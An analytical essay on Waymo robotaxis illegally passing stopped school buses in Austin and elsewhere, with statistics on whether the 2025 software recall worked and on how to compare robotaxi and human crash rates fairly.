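American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. Waymo's software was supposed to do this, but it also had a feature that kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces a conflict between the two to a release dated 20 August that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After a car stopped for a school bus, the software would sometimes determine that the car was in the bus's way and drive on.

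Most cars had the release by mid-September. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then went past the bus. Waymo found this case through its own monitoring, and the police had not issued a citation for it.

The best outside data come from the school district in Austin, Texas. All 519 of its buses had cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. But the district didn't notice that Waymo cars were illegally passing its buses until a case in Atlanta made the news and it reviewed its footage. An official says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the bus drivers had reported nothing.

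| Date | Event | Austin violations so far |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | School year begins | |
| 20 August | Waymo releases the faulty software | |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix | |
| 20 November | District asks Waymo to stop driving at school bus times | 19 |
| 1 December | District reports another citation | 20 |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for 3,067 cars | |
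| 14 January 2026 | District publishes a new total | 24 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked | |

Waymo refused to stop driving at those times. On 24 November, Topka (2025) asked the company on behalf of NHTSA whether it had a fix and would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The recall that followed took no cars off the road, because Waymo had already updated them all, but it recorded exactly which software releases had the fault.

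### Did the fix work?

The district soon concluded that it hadn't. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo, counts five violations after 5 November, the day Waymo wrote that software updates were in place. But all 19 violations on the district's list happened by 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo didn't finish installing the fix until 17 November. Some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software, so we can learn little about the fix from these cases without knowing which version each car was running.

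Leaving out the installation period gives a fairer comparison:

| Period | Software | Violations | Calendar weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August–4 November | Before the fix | 14 | 11.1 |
| 5–17 November | Mixed | 5 | 1.9 |
| 18 November–13 January | After the fix | 5 | 8.1 |

Four of the last five violations happened on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports. The other is the twentieth citation, which CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* mentions without giving the date of the violation. The table assumes it came after the fix. (Sources disagree slightly about the January total. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, gives 23.)

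The weekly rate seems to have halved, from 1.26 to 0.61. To test whether chance could explain this, let k₁ and k₂ be the counts before and after the fix, and E₁ and E₂ the exposure in each period. If the failure rate didn't change, each of the k₁ + k₂ violations had a probability of

E₂/(E₁ + E₂)

of falling in the later period. With calendar weeks as the exposure, that probability is 42%, so 8 of the 19 violations should have come after the fix. Five or fewer would occur about 12% of the time.

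But calendar weeks are the wrong exposure, because school buses hardly run during the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays. If those holidays took up three of the 8.1 weeks, the expected number after the fix drops to 6, and a count of five or fewer would occur about 41% of the time. The ratio of the new rate to the old one is

(k₂/E₂)/(k₁/E₁) = (5/5.1)/(14/11.1) = 0.77

with a 95% interval of 0.28 to 2.1. Most of the apparent improvement came from the holidays.

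Adjusting for any growth in driving would make Waymo's fix look more effective. If its cars met twice as many school buses per school week after the fix as before, the ratio would be 0.39, with an interval of 0.14 to 1.1. The district's documents don't include the number of encounters, so outsiders can't tell which figure is more accurate.

These counts are too small for a good test in any case. If exposure were equal before and after a fix, an analyst would need about 50 violations before it and 25 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had halved. No district should have to wait for that many violations, and Waymo could instead replay recorded encounters with the new software, much as OpenAI replays old conversations with a new model.

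### When there are more cameras or more people looking

The Austin cameras were in place before the school year began, and the district searched its footage back to the first day of school. The district was therefore probably about as likely to catch a violation before the fix as after it.

Other districts may have started looking for violations only after the story became national news. Suppose a district has cameras on 100 buses and records 10 violations in one term, then adds cameras to another 100 buses and records 12 in the next. The total rose, but if six of the 12 came from the original 100 buses, violations on those buses fell by 40%. The analyst should compare only the buses that had cameras in both terms.

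The same cameras record violations by human drivers, which offer another check. By the time Austin had recorded 19 Waymo violations, it had mailed more than 6,700 citations to all drivers since August, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo's share was about 1 in 350. Doubling the number of cameras should double both counts and leave that share unchanged, and school holidays should reduce both counts. The share would still rise if Waymo drove more or if other drivers improved. School Transportation News reports that yearly violations in Austin fell from at least 10,000 to a little over 7,000 after the camera programme started, so drivers there did improve over the longer term.

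### One failure mode with several causes

The fault behind Waymo's recall explains only part of the count. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 were in Austin, seven of the district's 19 violations must have had another cause or been missed in Waymo's analysis. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools have recorded violations since May 2025, before the faulty release.

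If the fix had worked perfectly but left those other seven untouched, the rate would have fallen to 0.37 (7/19) of its earlier level. The interval of 0.28 to 2.1 includes both 0.37 and 1 (no improvement), so the Austin counts are consistent with either a perfect fix for the recalled fault or a useless one.

A later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the events of 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

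This case counts as a car passing a stopped bus, but it isn't evidence against the software fix, because a remote assistant made the mistake. An analyst couldn't have learned this from the exact software version, and so needs both the outcome and the cause of each case.

Waymo and the district also ran a four-hour test in early December, using two Waymo cars and seven school buses in a district parking lot. Waymo's cars committed more violations afterward. A test that short can't rule out a rare failure, since even 100 correct stops in a row would be compatible with a 3% failure rate.

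### The latest position

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix, but it gives no total.

Most of the incidents would be expected to come after the fix even if it had helped, because schools were open for about 13 weeks between 19 August and the end of the installation, and for roughly 34 weeks in the following year. If Waymo's cars met the same number of buses each week, a fix that halved the failure rate would still leave 17 incidents after it for every 13 before. More people were also looking for violations after the fix.

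In Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If the incidents NHTSA counted stopped at about the same time, most of them happened in the roughly 15 school weeks after the fix. The period before the fix was nearly as long, at 13 weeks, so the weekly rate probably didn't fall far that winter, unless exposure or detection had increased a lot.

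The period since March, roughly 20 school weeks, is much better evidence of an improvement. At one citation a week, about Austin's rate after the fix, the chance of getting none in that time is about 1 in 500 million. If districts were still checking their cameras and issuing citations as before, something must have changed. The cause could have been a later software update, better-trained remote assistants or a change in where the cars drove. NHTSA could narrow this down because it has asked Waymo for the software version in each incident and for every relevant change to the system.

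### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Waymo told CBS News that its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses and handle thousands of encounters a week (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Testing the safety claim requires a failure rate per encounter for both groups, but nobody has published how often human drivers meet a stopped bus. Austin's police pointed out that about 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester didn't get a second ticket. Comparing Waymo with those drivers is unfair to the company, because it is the registered owner of a whole fleet and each human driver usually has one car.

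The evidence on crashes is stronger. Waymo says its cars have 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that independent analyses support the claim that the cars are safer.

Such percentages depend on which human driving the analyst chooses for comparison. In this invented example, people drive half their miles on city streets and half on freeways, while robotaxis drive only in the city:

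| Crashes per million miles | City streets | Freeways | All driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Robotaxis | 3 | none driven | 3 |

Compared with all human driving, the robotaxis have 20% more crashes. On the streets where they actually drive, they have 25% fewer. To make a fair comparison, the analyst weights the human rate for each type of road by the robotaxis' share of miles on it:

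comparison rate = Σ (robotaxis' share of miles on road type i) × (human crash rate on road type i)

The same method can adjust for the city, time of day and weather, as long as equally detailed data on human driving exist.

Unreported human crashes are harder to adjust for. Robotaxi companies have to report many small collisions that two human drivers would settle between themselves. If police records show 2 human crashes per million miles and half of all crashes go unrecorded, the real rate is 4. A robotaxi fleet with 3 crashes per million miles would then look 50% worse than human drivers without the correction and 25% better with it. Crashes involving airbag deployments or serious injuries can be compared more reliably because fewer of them go unrecorded.

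Critics can also object that robotaxis drive some of their miles empty, as the car in Austin did on 12 January. If the car is empty, a crash can injure fewer people, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. An analyst can check this by comparing crashes of similar force, or by counting only injuries to people outside the car.

The comparison also depends on which human driver is used. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a robotaxi could beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. After its car hit the child in Santa Monica, Waymo used a stricter standard, a fully attentive driver. It said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that in its model an attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This seems to assume the same approach speed, but a careful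 driver might have gone more slowly past a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is examining how the cars behave in school zones, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

Deaths are still too rare for a precise comparison. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, which is about 100 million a year. At that pace, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 30% chance of going a year without a fatal crash.

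### What a mile leaves out

A mile is a better unit of exposure than a chat. It is the same length for every company, the car records it automatically, and a long drive exposes the car to many ordinary hazards. A chat may be a one-word greeting or a coding task with hundreds of steps, and a new model version can change how long chats last. If users split a long chat into five short ones, the failure rate per chat falls even though the assistant makes as many mistakes as before.

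But some miles are riskier than others. A company that expands from city streets to freeways can halve its crash rate without improving its software. Bad weather raises the rate, unless the company takes its cars off the road when it rains. A fair comparison of two software versions therefore needs miles from similar roads in similar conditions, ideally from cars assigned a version at random.

Miles driven with a human supervisor need to be counted separately. If the software alone would cause 10 crashes per million miles and a supervisor prevents nine of them, removing the supervisor raises the crash rate tenfold even though the software hasn't changed. Driver-assistance systems raise a similar problem, because their crash rate depends on both the car and the driver.

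Even perfectly matched miles may be the wrong unit for measuring a specific failure. Austin's 1.5 school bus violations a week come to 0.75 per million miles of Waymo's national driving. Waymo could have halved that rate by adding two million miles a week at night, when no school buses are running. The fault caused no collisions, so it wouldn't have appeared in a crash rate.

The right denominator is the number of times a car met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number, for each of its cars, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It is uncertain whether outsiders will see it. In the Santa Monica investigation, NHTSA asked for a similar count of trips through school zones, and the public copy of Waymo's reply appears to leave the answer blank.
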